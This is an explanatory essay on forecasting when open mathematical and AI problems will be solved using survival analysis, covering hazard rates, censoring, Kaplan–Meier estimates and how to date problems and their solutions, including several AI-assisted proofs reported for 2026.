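# Forecasting when hard open AI problems will be solved from how long past problems took

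## What survival analysis can say about unsolved problems

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. It grew out of the study of human deaths, and doctors still use it to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis, but it works for any event with a date. Companies use it to predict when a customer will cancel a subscription, and *Assessing the Performance of Question-and-Answer Communities Using Survival Analysis* (2014) applies it to the number of minutes before somebody resolves a question on a web forum.

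A few forecasters have applied the same tools to research problems that stay open for decades. They record how many years past problems stayed open and use those durations to estimate the chance that a problem still open today will be solved by a given year. They first tried this on mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. Researchers interested in the future of AI then proposed the mathematical record as a starting point for forecasting open theoretical problems in AI.

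### Why look at other problems

Even people who understand a problem well often can't say when it will be solved, which is one reason to forecast from how long past problems took. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) describes it as the most important problem in its field and also as out of reach. Lipton's *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) mentions that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams puts only 80% on P and NP being different, but that probability doesn't indicate when anyone will prove it. An expert could be 99% sure of the answer and have no idea whether the proof is five years away or two hundred, because the proof probably needs an idea that nobody has had yet. To estimate when that idea will come, an expert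 would have to understand it well enough to have most of the proof already.

Insurers have dealt with the same kind of uncertainty for centuries. Chen (2024) recounts in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* how Halley, in 1693, used a table of deaths from the city now called Wrocław to compute the chance of dying within the next year, and priced annuities from those chances. He could set a price from the group's death rates without knowing when any particular buyer would die.

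A forecaster of research problems hopes for something similar, a probability to hold before looking at the details of the problem, which specific knowledge can then push up or down. Statisticians call this a prior. Even a vague one has uses. Someone deciding whether to fund a ten-year research programme, or drawing up a plan that works only if a certain problem falls within ten years, needs some number, and without a prior the number tends to come from the people working on the problem. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who made the case for forecasting from past cases, found that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, sometimes even when they know that similar projects took longer. (Outside observers tend to err the other way.)

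Lipton objects that a forecast of this kind for P versus NP uses only the problem's prominence and age, with no insight into the problem itself, and asks how it is better than a wild guess. I think it is better to the extent that the past problems resemble the one in question and people keep solving such problems at the same rate. Mortality forecasts like Halley's meet both conditions, because there are many deaths to count and death rates change slowly. The collections of mathematical conjectures contain only about a hundred cases, spread over centuries in which mathematics changed a great deal. A forecaster can also assume that everyone will eventually die, but not that people will eventually solve every problem.

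### A hundred problems from the same year

Suppose mathematicians posed 100 problems in 1900, and a historian checks on them every year afterwards. Every problem's start date, when it begins to count as open, is 1900. Each problem's time to solution is the number of years from its start date to the solution that the field accepts.

The share of the 100 still unsolved after a given number of years is the survival function, written S(t). It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard rate is the chance per year that somebody solves a problem, given that it is still open. The condition at the end of that definition matters, because the historian divides each year's solutions by the number of problems still open, not by the original 100. Suppose the hazard rate is 2% a year throughout. Then the 100 problems would go roughly like this:

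| Years since 1900 | Problems still open | Solutions expected in the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 82 | 1.6 |
| 35 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.3 |
| 150 | 5 | 0.1 |

Solutions become rarer only because fewer problems remain open. A problem still unsolved in 1960 is as likely to be solved that year as it was in 1900. The half-life, the time in which half of the open problems are solved, is about 35 years whether counting starts in 1900 or 1960.

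Now suppose that the historian has to publish in 1960. Seventy problems have a known time to solution. The other 30 are censored, meaning the historian knows only that each takes more than 60 years to solve. Dropping them and averaging the other 70 gives about 24 years, while the true average in this example is 50. Counting the 30 as if they had all been solved in 1960 gives 35, which is still too low. Chen illustrates the general problem with coma patients. Those who have not yet woken may differ from the rest in ways that affect the estimate, so excluding them distorts it. Excluding unsolved problems makes the estimate too optimistic, because they include the hardest ones.

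The last term is the reference class, the set of past problems that the forecaster thinks resemble the current one. In the example, it is the class of 1900. Forecasters may disagree about which class to use, because any real problem belongs to many sets (all conjectures, conjectures in number theory, conjectures with a cash prize), and each set may have its own hazard rate.

### The formula for a constant hazard

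If the hazard rate is the same every year, one number describes the whole curve. The hazard rate is the speed at which S(t) falls, divided by S(t) itself. A curve that starts at 1 and always falls in the same proportion h to its own height has to be

S(t) = exp(−ht)

Setting S(t) to one half gives ht = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so the half-life is 0.693/h. The mean time to solution is the area under the survival curve, which is 1/h. With h = 0.02, the half-life is about 35 years and the mean is 50 years. The mean is longer because a few problems stay open for a very long time and raise the average.

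A constant hazard gives an exponential survival function, the only kind without memory, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains in a short review of the mathematics. A problem's own age then carries no information about how much longer it will last, so the forecast depends entirely on the ages of other problems. With h = 0.02 per year, for example, a problem that has been open for 80 years has the same 18% chance of being solved in the next decade as one posed last week.

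Hazards need not be constant. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a guide for cancer researchers, gives medical examples in which the hazard changes with time. It rises for leukaemia patients and falls for patients recovering from surgery. Either could hold for research problems. The hazard might rise as people build better tools. It might also fall, even if no single problem gets harder. Suppose 50 of the 100 problems are easy, with a hazard of 10% a year, and 50 are hard, with a hazard of 1%. The group's hazard starts at 5.5%. After 30 years, two or three easy problems and about 37 hard ones remain, and the group's hazard has dropped to about 1.6%. In a mixed group like this, the longer a problem has gone unsolved, the more likely it is to be a hard one.

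The hazard can also change with calendar time, regardless of how old the problems are, and there is some reason to think it is changing now. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical research questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. For 55 of them, the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics. Some of the candidate questions came from public releases of AI-produced solutions, so AI's share of solutions across mathematics may well be lower. Still, waiting times from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries include no comparable contribution from AI.

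### Where the idea came from

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland published a short piece in *New Scientist* that used the waiting times of 18 solved mathematical problems to estimate when P versus NP would be solved. They gave it roughly even odds by 2024. One reader pointed out that the sample left out problems that were still open. A reply in the magazine in early February 2011 disputed the assumption that the past rate would continue, since there are now many more mathematicians and they have much better tools.

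In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) tested the idea on a larger set of 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 84 of them still open. They found the growth of mathematics too strong and the data too limited for a meaningful conclusion, though they could not reject the simplest model, a constant hazard of 0.01 a year. According to Asher, Arbesman later described the waiting times as heavy-tailed, meaning that very long waits are more common than a constant hazard would produce, and said this makes it hard to predict how much longer an old problem will last.

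AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, brought this approach to AI forecasting. It had collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020, this time treating the open ones as censored cases. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) reports that a constant hazard with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, and summarises this as "about 100 years". Hisano and Sornette's figure of 100 years is a mean, so the two are not directly comparable. Their hazard of 0.01 per year implies a half-life of 69 years, while a half-life of 117 years implies a mean of about 169.

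Bergal's only claim about AI is that, to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI are similar to mathematical problems, the time it took to solve the mathematical ones may help in forming a prior on how long the AI ones will take. Bergal doesn't assert that the two kinds of problem are similar and offers no evidence on the page about whether they are. Bergal also doesn't propose the half-life as a forecast for any particular AI problem.

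### What counts as a hard open AI problem

These are problems about AI, regardless of who solves them. Researchers have stated each problem, but the field has not accepted a solution, and nobody can say with any confidence how far off one is.

Eliciting latent knowledge is an example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the problem of training an AI agent to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the human questioner cannot observe. Training can reward true answers when the human can check them, but otherwise it may reward answers that merely look true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) traces the problem to a 2021 work by Christiano and colleagues, proposes a design that would address part of it, and acknowledges that the problem is not fully resolved.

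A second example comes from interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside neural networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which holds that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding. If the conjecture is false, much of interpretability may be unworkable. The paper gives no argument that the conjecture is true and says that even its formulation needs further work.

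Learning theory, the mathematics of what a machine can learn from data, has more conventional cases. Yao and colleagues audited the 118 papers from 2003 to 2026 in the open-problem track of the field's main conference. Their collection lists 14 problems from those papers as open and 16 as partially solved.

Forecasting when an open problem will be solved is different from forecasting a benchmark score. A benchmark is usually a set of tasks with known answers, and a system can get every one right without anybody learning anything new about the subject. Scores also change gradually, and systems break records repeatedly. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) studies the waiting times between successive records on thousands of tasks, 385 of them in AI, and finds that these times are heavy-tailed. But the time between records is a different quantity from the time taken to solve a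 problem that people solve only once, and mixing the two in one reference class would make the resulting hazard rate hard to interpret.

Some benchmarks now consist of open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of AI systems on 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, and the four other models resolved none. In a survival analysis, each resolution is an event with a date, and the 63 conjectures still open at the time of writing are censored cases.

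A date for general AI is yet another kind of forecast. It concerns a broad range of abilities, and general AI has never arrived before, so there are no past waiting times to collect. Somebody might solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge years before general AI arrives, or long after.

Forecasters borrow from mathematics because AI has so little history of its own. Of the 12,151 problem records that Yao and colleagues gathered, 11,349 are in mathematics and 70 are in machine learning. The AI problems are also young. If eliciting latent knowledge dates from 2021, it has been open for five years. Even with a hazard of 2% a year, about nine problems in ten would still be open at that age, so a forecaster can learn very little from the fact that this one is still unsolved.

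How long past problems took is a better guide for some open AI problems than for others. Many of the learning-theory questions are effectively mathematical conjectures, which a proof or a counterexample would settle. Solving eliciting latent knowledge requires a training method that works, and people could disagree for a long time about whether a given method does. The exact statement of explanatory optimism is not yet clear, so a forecaster has no firm start date and no test for when the problem is resolved.

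## Defining the problem, its start date and its solution

Each row in a dataset of past problems needs a statement of what was open, a start date, and either the date of the accepted solution or a note that there isn't one yet. For many famous problems, at least one of these entries depends on a choice that forecasters have to make before they compute anything.

### Start dates

P versus NP has two plausible start dates. Kurt Gödel raised the question in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956, and Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971. In 2026 that makes the problem either 70 or 55 years old.

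The choice of start date affects any forecast that uses the problem's age, but not one that assumes a constant hazard. Writing about P versus NP in 2019, Lipton tried a rule that gives a problem a 50% chance of lasting between one-third and three times its current age from now. Counting from Gödel's letter, he got a range of 2040 to 2208. Counting from Cook's paper, the same rule gives 2035 to 2163.

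Start dates also affect the hazard rate that forecasters estimate from solved problems. Ten problems that each took 50 years imply a hazard of 2% a year. If a historian finds an earlier letter stating each problem and moves every start date back by 15 years, the estimate drops to about 1.5%.

The honeycomb conjecture is an extreme case. It holds that a grid of hexagons divides a plane into equal areas with the least total perimeter. Somebody had written it down by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999, which gives a time to solution of 2,034 years. If the hazard were a constant 1% a year, a problem would have roughly one chance in 700 million of lasting that long. Either the constant hazard is wrong for such problems, or a remark from antiquity is not the same kind of start date as a conjecture in a modern journal, and probably both are true.

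Hisano and Sornette removed more than a dozen conjectures because they couldn't establish when each one was posed or solved. This avoids guesswork, but old problems are the most likely to have unclear start dates, so it may also exclude some of the problems that stayed open longest.

A prize announcement makes a poor start date. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 because they had already resisted many attempts, so counting from 2000 leaves out the years of failure that put them on the list. A better start date is that of the first statement precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a given proof settles the problem, which for P versus NP is 1971. The date of any earlier, vaguer statement can go in a second column, so that the forecaster can rerun the estimate and see how much it changes.

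### Partial solutions

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of n numbers into another using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes space near each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* (2026), Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller generalised it to any number of dimensions in 1939.

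On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that this also settles the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

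The counterexample looks secure. Earlier claimed proofs of the conjecture, including attempts by the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, failed because of subtle errors in long arguments, but a reader can check this counterexample by hand in a few minutes by substituting the three points. Several independent mathematicians have verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs further examples and checks the identities in exact arithmetic. The conjecture holds in one dimension, and the two-dimensional case was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

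A dataset should give this conjecture two rows. The two-dimensional conjecture dates from 1884 and is still unsolved, so its row is censored at 142 years. The conjecture for all dimensions dates from 1939 and was solved after 87 years, since a disproof settles a problem just as a proof does. A single row running from 1884 to 2026 would wrongly record Kraus's two-dimensional problem as solved. Separate rows for three dimensions, four dimensions and so on would count one discovery many times.

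The split is fair because Kraus stated the two-dimensional case separately, long before anyone knew how either case would turn out. If forecasters split problems only after someone has solved a part, they add solved parts to the data because they were solved, and so overestimate the hazard rate.

The Yang–Mills problem, also on the Clay list, asks for a proof that a theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of soundness, and on 10 November a committee of five outside physicists that the company had convened said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, guessing that the mass gap is "pretty far off". Clay posed both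 parts as one problem, so its row stays open and the partial result goes in a separate column.

### Problems that only look open

A problem listed as open may already have been solved, because the list's editors may not have seen the solution. In 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a database of the conjectures of Paul Erdős, who left well over a thousand. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had identified ten problems marked "Open" in the database that mathematicians had already solved in published work. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, explain that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

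That December, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system, on the 700 problems then marked "Open". It produced a meaningful answer for 13 of them, and 8 of those turned out to have earlier solutions. At least 8 of the 700 were therefore wrongly marked "Open". The total is unknown, and the 8-in-13 rate can't be applied to the whole list because Aletheia could answer only the easier problems.

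A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. That problem was never open, so a dataset should leave it out.

Recording solved problems as still open, and therefore censored, makes problems seem to last longer than they do. The historian should correct these records using the date of the original solution, which for Problem 1089 is 1981. Entering 2025 for every solution that an AI search turned up that year would create a false burst of solutions. False openness is probably less common among famous conjectures than obscure ones, since more people would notice a solution.

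### What counts as a solution

Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its Millennium Prize in 2010. A forecaster could reasonably count either year as the solution date. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the institute considers an award only after the solution has appeared in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have broadly accepted the solution.

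Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a forecasting site, asks when an AI will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Anyone can look up a publication date, and referees catch some errors, but the date also depends on how long the journal takes. A delay of a couple of years hardly matters for a problem that has been open for a century, but it may decide the answer when the question is whether somebody will solve the problem by the end of next year.

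A formal proof is much quicker to check because the author writes it in a language such as Lean and a computer verifies every step. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof, which he developed with Claude, is about 17 million lines long. The next day two organisations from the Lean community certified the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

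Lean checks that the code proves the claim at the top of the file, but someone still has to confirm that this claim is the actual problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools compared the claim with the version in Mathlib, the community's shared library. No human yet understands the whole proof, and the Clay institute wants understanding as well as correctness, so any prize may come years after certification.

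The date a solution is announced, before outside checks, is the earliest date to use and the least reliable. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result began as an announcement and is now partway to acceptance. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI released a written proof by an internal AI system that it does not always do so, along with a Lean version. The same day, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Three days later, the Clay institute wrote more cautiously in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently" been settled.

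Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version and found that they don't match. For example, one lemma in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function to reach its bound, while the closest Lean theorem needs five because it is proved in a different way. In a simpler test, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true inequality and asked for a Lean version. The model fixed the mistake and returned a correct proof. A successful Lean check therefore doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct.

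Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports Hansen's view that the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the code is a minor worry for someone recording a time to solution, because the theorem has to be true but it doesn't matter which proof shows it.

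The exact statement of the problem matters more. Clay poses it in four versions, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have solved the two labelled C and D, in which a smooth outside force may push the fluid. Solving either is enough under Clay's wording, but OpenAI's result would leave open the case with no outside force. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof for that case too, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted that they had yet to release a numerical certificate the proof depends on.

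In early December 2026, the Clay institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem was settled. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* relayed a BBC News report that people had not verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution as confidently as the Riemann proof. Time to solution ends when a solution is accepted, so the main analysis should treat Navier–Stokes as censored for now. A second run should count it as solved on 8 September.

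A solution should count only if it is accepted, but its end date should be the day it became public. If this proof is accepted, its row should end on 8 September. By the same rule, the row for the Poincaré conjecture ends in 2002. One row in a hundred won't change the estimate much, but AI is producing many results that await this kind of scrutiny. OpenAI released 706 at once in October 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

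### AI problems without a final proof

Most AI problems don't end with a theorem, so the forecaster has to say in advance what success would look like. One option is a threshold score on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, which gives a clear date if the tasks are sound. The Erdős database has become a benchmark for AI systems, but it contained errors that would have made a threshold unreliable. Experts judged 63 of Aletheia's answers technically correct, but only 13 addressed what Erdős had meant to ask. In the other 50 cases, the listed statement contained a mistake or Aletheia read a technical term in a valid but unintended sense, which often made the question trivial. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but the wording itself was flawed. If a forecaster had set the threshold at an AI solving 50 of the open problems, a literal count would have passed it that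 December.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the text of a survey of AI researchers, counts a task as feasible if at least one of the labs with the most resources could get it working in less than a year if it chose to. Under this definition, a task doesn't count as unsolved merely because no lab is interested in it. For example, one of the survey's tasks is folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, which labs might never try to automate.

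Nobody observes the date on which a task becomes feasible. A public demonstration shows that the date has passed, perhaps years earlier, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Success at some of the tasks is also a matter of judgment. It is easy to score whether a system beats the best players of the computer game StarCraft 2 at least half the time, but harder to score whether it handles phone banking "without annoying customers more than humans".

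Adoption leaves records, such as sales or the number of companies using a system, but price, law and habit affect it. The survey's instructions for estimating when machines could do whole occupations included "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Each criterion has a serious gap when applied to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it believes. A benchmark needs answers that the graders know, but the problem is about beliefs that humans can't check. A panel asked about feasibility would have to know what a working method looks like, which is most of the problem. Companies might adopt a method that doesn't work, since its failures would be hard to see. The best available compromise is probably a public demonstration on hidden test cases, judged by people named in advance. This would only show when a narrower problem was solved, and forecasters should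 say which one.

### Problems that may never be solved

Mathematicians sometimes prove that a statement can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms. Metaculus counts such a result as settling a Millennium problem, and a dataset should do the same, because the result ends the search. The dataset should also count an impossibility proof as settling a precisely stated AI problem.

Other problems may simply stay open. Suppose that a share p of problems will never be solved and the rest have a constant hazard h. The survival function is then

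S(t) = p + (1 − p)exp(−ht)

and it levels off at p instead of falling to zero. Statisticians call this a cure model, after the patients who never relapse. With p at 10% and h at 2% a year, 22% of problems are still open after a century, and nearly half of those will stay open for good.

A small dataset can hardly distinguish this model from one with a lower hazard and no unsolvable problems. A constant hazard of 1.5% a year also leaves 22% of problems open after a century. After 50 years, 43% are open under the first model and 47% under the second, a difference too small to detect reliably with a hundred cases. After 200 years, the figures are 12% and 5%. Forecasts for the oldest problems therefore depend on an assumption about p that the data barely constrain.

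A field can also drop a problem because the question turns out to make no sense. Explanatory optimism, the conjecture that AI systems have few vital concepts beyond human understanding, could end this way if nobody finds a satisfactory formulation. Dropped problems need their own label, because treating them as ordinary censored cases assumes that they had the same prospects as the problems people kept working on, which is doubtful.

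### Checklist

1. Write out the exact statement, including any versions or dimensions, before looking up whether anyone has solved it.
2. Date it from its first precise statement, and record any earlier origin separately.
3. Search the literature for old solutions, including answers to the same question under another name.
4. Give a part its own row only if somebody had stated it separately beforehand.
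5. Choose the standard of acceptance, and date an accepted solution from the day it became public.
6. Mark claims still under review, and run the estimate with and without them.
7. For an AI problem, name the test and the judges, and say what happens if the test turns out to be faulty.
8. Decide how to record undecidable, impossible and abandoned problems.

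## Collecting past problems and estimating the curve

Once the dates are settled, estimating the curve takes only a few lines of arithmetic, as an example with eight invented problems shows. Choosing which past problems to include is harder, and it can affect the estimate more than the choice of formula does.

### Eight invented problems

Suppose mathematicians solved four problems after 5, 12, 30 and 60 years, and four others are still open after 10, 25, 50 and 90 years. We can't find the share of such problems that last more than 60 years by simple counting, because nobody knows whether the three youngest open problems will last that long.

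The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It stops at each age at which somebody solved a problem and looks only at the problems still at risk, meaning those that the historian has seen stay open up to that age. If n problems are at risk and mathematicians solve d of them at that age, the share surviving the step is 1 − d/n. The survival function S(t) is the product of all these shares up to age t:

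| Age in years | Problems at risk | Solved | Share surviving the step | S(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.547 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.273 |

The problem that is still open at age 10 counts among the eight at age 5 but not among the six at age 12, because it could still be solved at age 11. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* gives the same rule for patients whom doctors lose contact with, who count in the denominator until then and never in the numerator. The curve doesn't move when an open problem drops out, but each later step is larger because fewer problems remain. Only two are left by age 60, so solving one of them halves the curve.

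The method works for any search that may end before it succeeds. *Too much information* applies it to programs that look for solutions to logical formulas. Some formulas take so long that the researchers have to stop the run.

If the forecaster is willing to assume a constant hazard h, there is a shorter route. A problem solved at age t contributes h·exp(−ht) to the probability of the data, and a problem still open at age t contributes exp(−ht). The eight ages add up to 282 years, so the whole dataset has probability h⁴·exp(−282h). This is largest when 4/h = 282, which gives

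h = 4/282 = 0.014 a year

The hazard rate is the number of solutions divided by the total years at risk, including the years the open problems have gone unsolved so far. This gives a mean time to solution of about 70 years and a half-life of about 49. Averaging the solution times of only the four solved problems gives 27 years.

This mistake is tempting because lists of solved problems are easy to find. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of conjectures proved since 1960, with the years they were posed and proved. The first four took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years, an average of 42.5. Even a much longer table of this kind couldn't give a hazard rate, because it would leave out the conjectures that stayed open.

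The constant-hazard curve fits the invented data well enough. At age 60 it is at 0.43, within the Kaplan–Meier step from 0.547 down to 0.273, and it passes through the other three steps too. But eight problems are hardly enough to rule out a constant hazard. With four solutions, a 95% interval for the hazard rate runs from about 0.004 to 0.036 a year, or a half-life of 19 to 180 years. The precision depends on the number of solved problems, and adding more open ones barely helps. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number solved, which is 50% for four solutions and 13% for sixty.

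### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

In January 2012, Hisano and Sornette had 60 solved conjectures and 84 open ones from Wikipedia's list. They couldn't show that the list was representative, but used it because they knew of no better source.

They drew one curve for the times the solved conjectures took to solve and another for the ages of the open ones, rather than combining the two groups in a Kaplan–Meier curve. If the hazard is constant, the two curves should have the same shape, so comparing them tests that assumption.

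Both curves needed a correction, because mathematicians pose more conjectures every year. On this list the number grew by about 2% a year, close to the 1.8% growth of the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. Someone looking in 2012 can see a wait of 200 years only if the conjecture dates from 1812 or earlier, and at 2% growth, mathematicians in 1812 were posing conjectures at only about a fiftieth of the 2012 rate. Very long waits are therefore rare in the data even if most conjectures would last for centuries. If f(τ) is the true distribution of times to solution and a is the growth rate, the number of solved conjectures with time τ is proportional to

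exp(−aτ) · f(τ)

Since f(τ) eventually falls too, the observed times must thin out by at least 2% a year in the long run. A Kaplan–Meier curve needs no such correction, as long as the hazard depends only on a problem's age and the list includes the young problems, which drop out of the count early.

The curve for the open conjectures lay above this 2% limit, which shouldn't be possible with a complete list. Hisano and Sornette concluded that many conjectures with short or medium waits were missing. They removed every conjecture with a wait of less than 20 years, whether solved or open, which left 42 solved and 80 open. Both curves then followed the limit, apart from the four longest waits. The 2% line in this plot shows the growth of new conjectures, but Lipton mistakes it for a solution rate that fits better once the short waits are gone.

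To estimate the hazard, they generated artificial catalogues of conjectures in which the number of new conjectures per year grew by 2% annually. They drew each conjecture's time to solution at random from one of four families of distributions. They then adjusted each family's parameters until its catalogue matched the observed curves and the ratio of 42 to 80. The last three columns below are based on the best-fitting parameters.

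| Distribution | Best parameters | Median, years | Mean, years | Still open after 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | rate 0.01 | 69 | 100 | 14% |
| Lognormal | μ = 4.2, σ = 1.2 | 67 | 137 | 18% |
| Inverse Gaussian | μ = 72.25, λ = 170 | 60 | 72 | 2% |
| Burr type III | c = 0.5, d = 3 | 15 | infinite | 19% |

Distributions with an exponential tail seemed to fit slightly better, but Hisano and Sornette found no significant difference between the four. They chose the exponential because it is the simplest. The data can't establish whether it takes 15 years or 69 for half of all conjectures to be solved, partly because the cut-off removed the cases that would show what happens in the first 20 years. The inverse Gaussian and the exponential also give estimates that differ by a factor of six for how many conjectures last two centuries, and very few conjectures are old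 enough to show which is right.

Much of the best estimate of 0.01 a year comes from the ratio of solved to open conjectures and the rate at which the stock of open conjectures grows. If that stock grows at rate a and mathematicians solve a share h of it each year (the hazard), the total solved so far settles at h/a times the number open. With 42 solved, 80 open and 2% growth, h is 0.0105. Without the 20-year cut-off, the counts are 60 solved and 84 open, and h is 0.014, so the cut-off alone lowers this rough estimate by about a quarter. Any percentage error in the growth rate causes the same percentage error in h.

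The estimate and the plots also don't fully agree. With a hazard of 0.01 on top of 2% growth, the number of observed waits should fall by 3% for each additional year of length. The actual waits followed the 2% line, so long waits were more common than the model predicts. Hisano and Sornette acknowledge that about six solved conjectures depart clearly from their best model.

Hisano and Sornette wanted to measure mathematicians' productivity, but growth in the number of mathematicians would hide a gradual rise in productivity. They concluded that the data couldn't support a firm answer, yet still used a rate of 0.01 a year to forecast P versus NP. For the journal version (2014), they changed the title to *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* and kept the negative conclusion in the abstract. Anyone who quotes the 100-year average should probably quote that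 conclusion too.

### The AI Impacts curve

The 117-year half-life that Bergal reports comes from a simpler analysis. AI Impacts estimated one Kaplan–Meier curve from its solved and open conjectures, then used a spreadsheet function to fit an exponential curve to it.

The function uses the logarithm of S(t), so AI Impacts left out the last point, at 750 years, where S(t) is zero and has no logarithm. A Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero whenever the problem with the longest recorded wait has been solved, even if many younger problems are still open. Bergal remarks that the point seems to fit reasonably well anyway, and the fitted curve is only about 1% by then, but a point that depends on one conjecture is weak support. Bergal also warns that the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points.

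The half-life of 117 years corresponds to a hazard of 0.6% a year, compared with 69 years and 1.0% for Hisano and Sornette. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because sixty solved conjectures would put the half-life between about 54 and 91 years if the hazard is constant, and because the two lists probably share many conjectures, since both came from Wikipedia.

The fitting method is a more likely cause. Fitting a line to the logarithms of a Kaplan–Meier curve gives every point the same weight, whether two problems or a hundred were still at risk. For the eight invented problems, this gives a half-life of 33 years, while estimating the hazard as solutions divided by years at risk gives 49. In the conjecture data, the line may well have made the half-life longer instead. The points stretch over several centuries, and the old problems at the far end are likely to be hard ones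 with a low hazard, which flattens the line. Hisano and Sornette treated the longest waits as outliers and also fitted their model to the ratio of solved to open conjectures, so the far end had less influence on their result.

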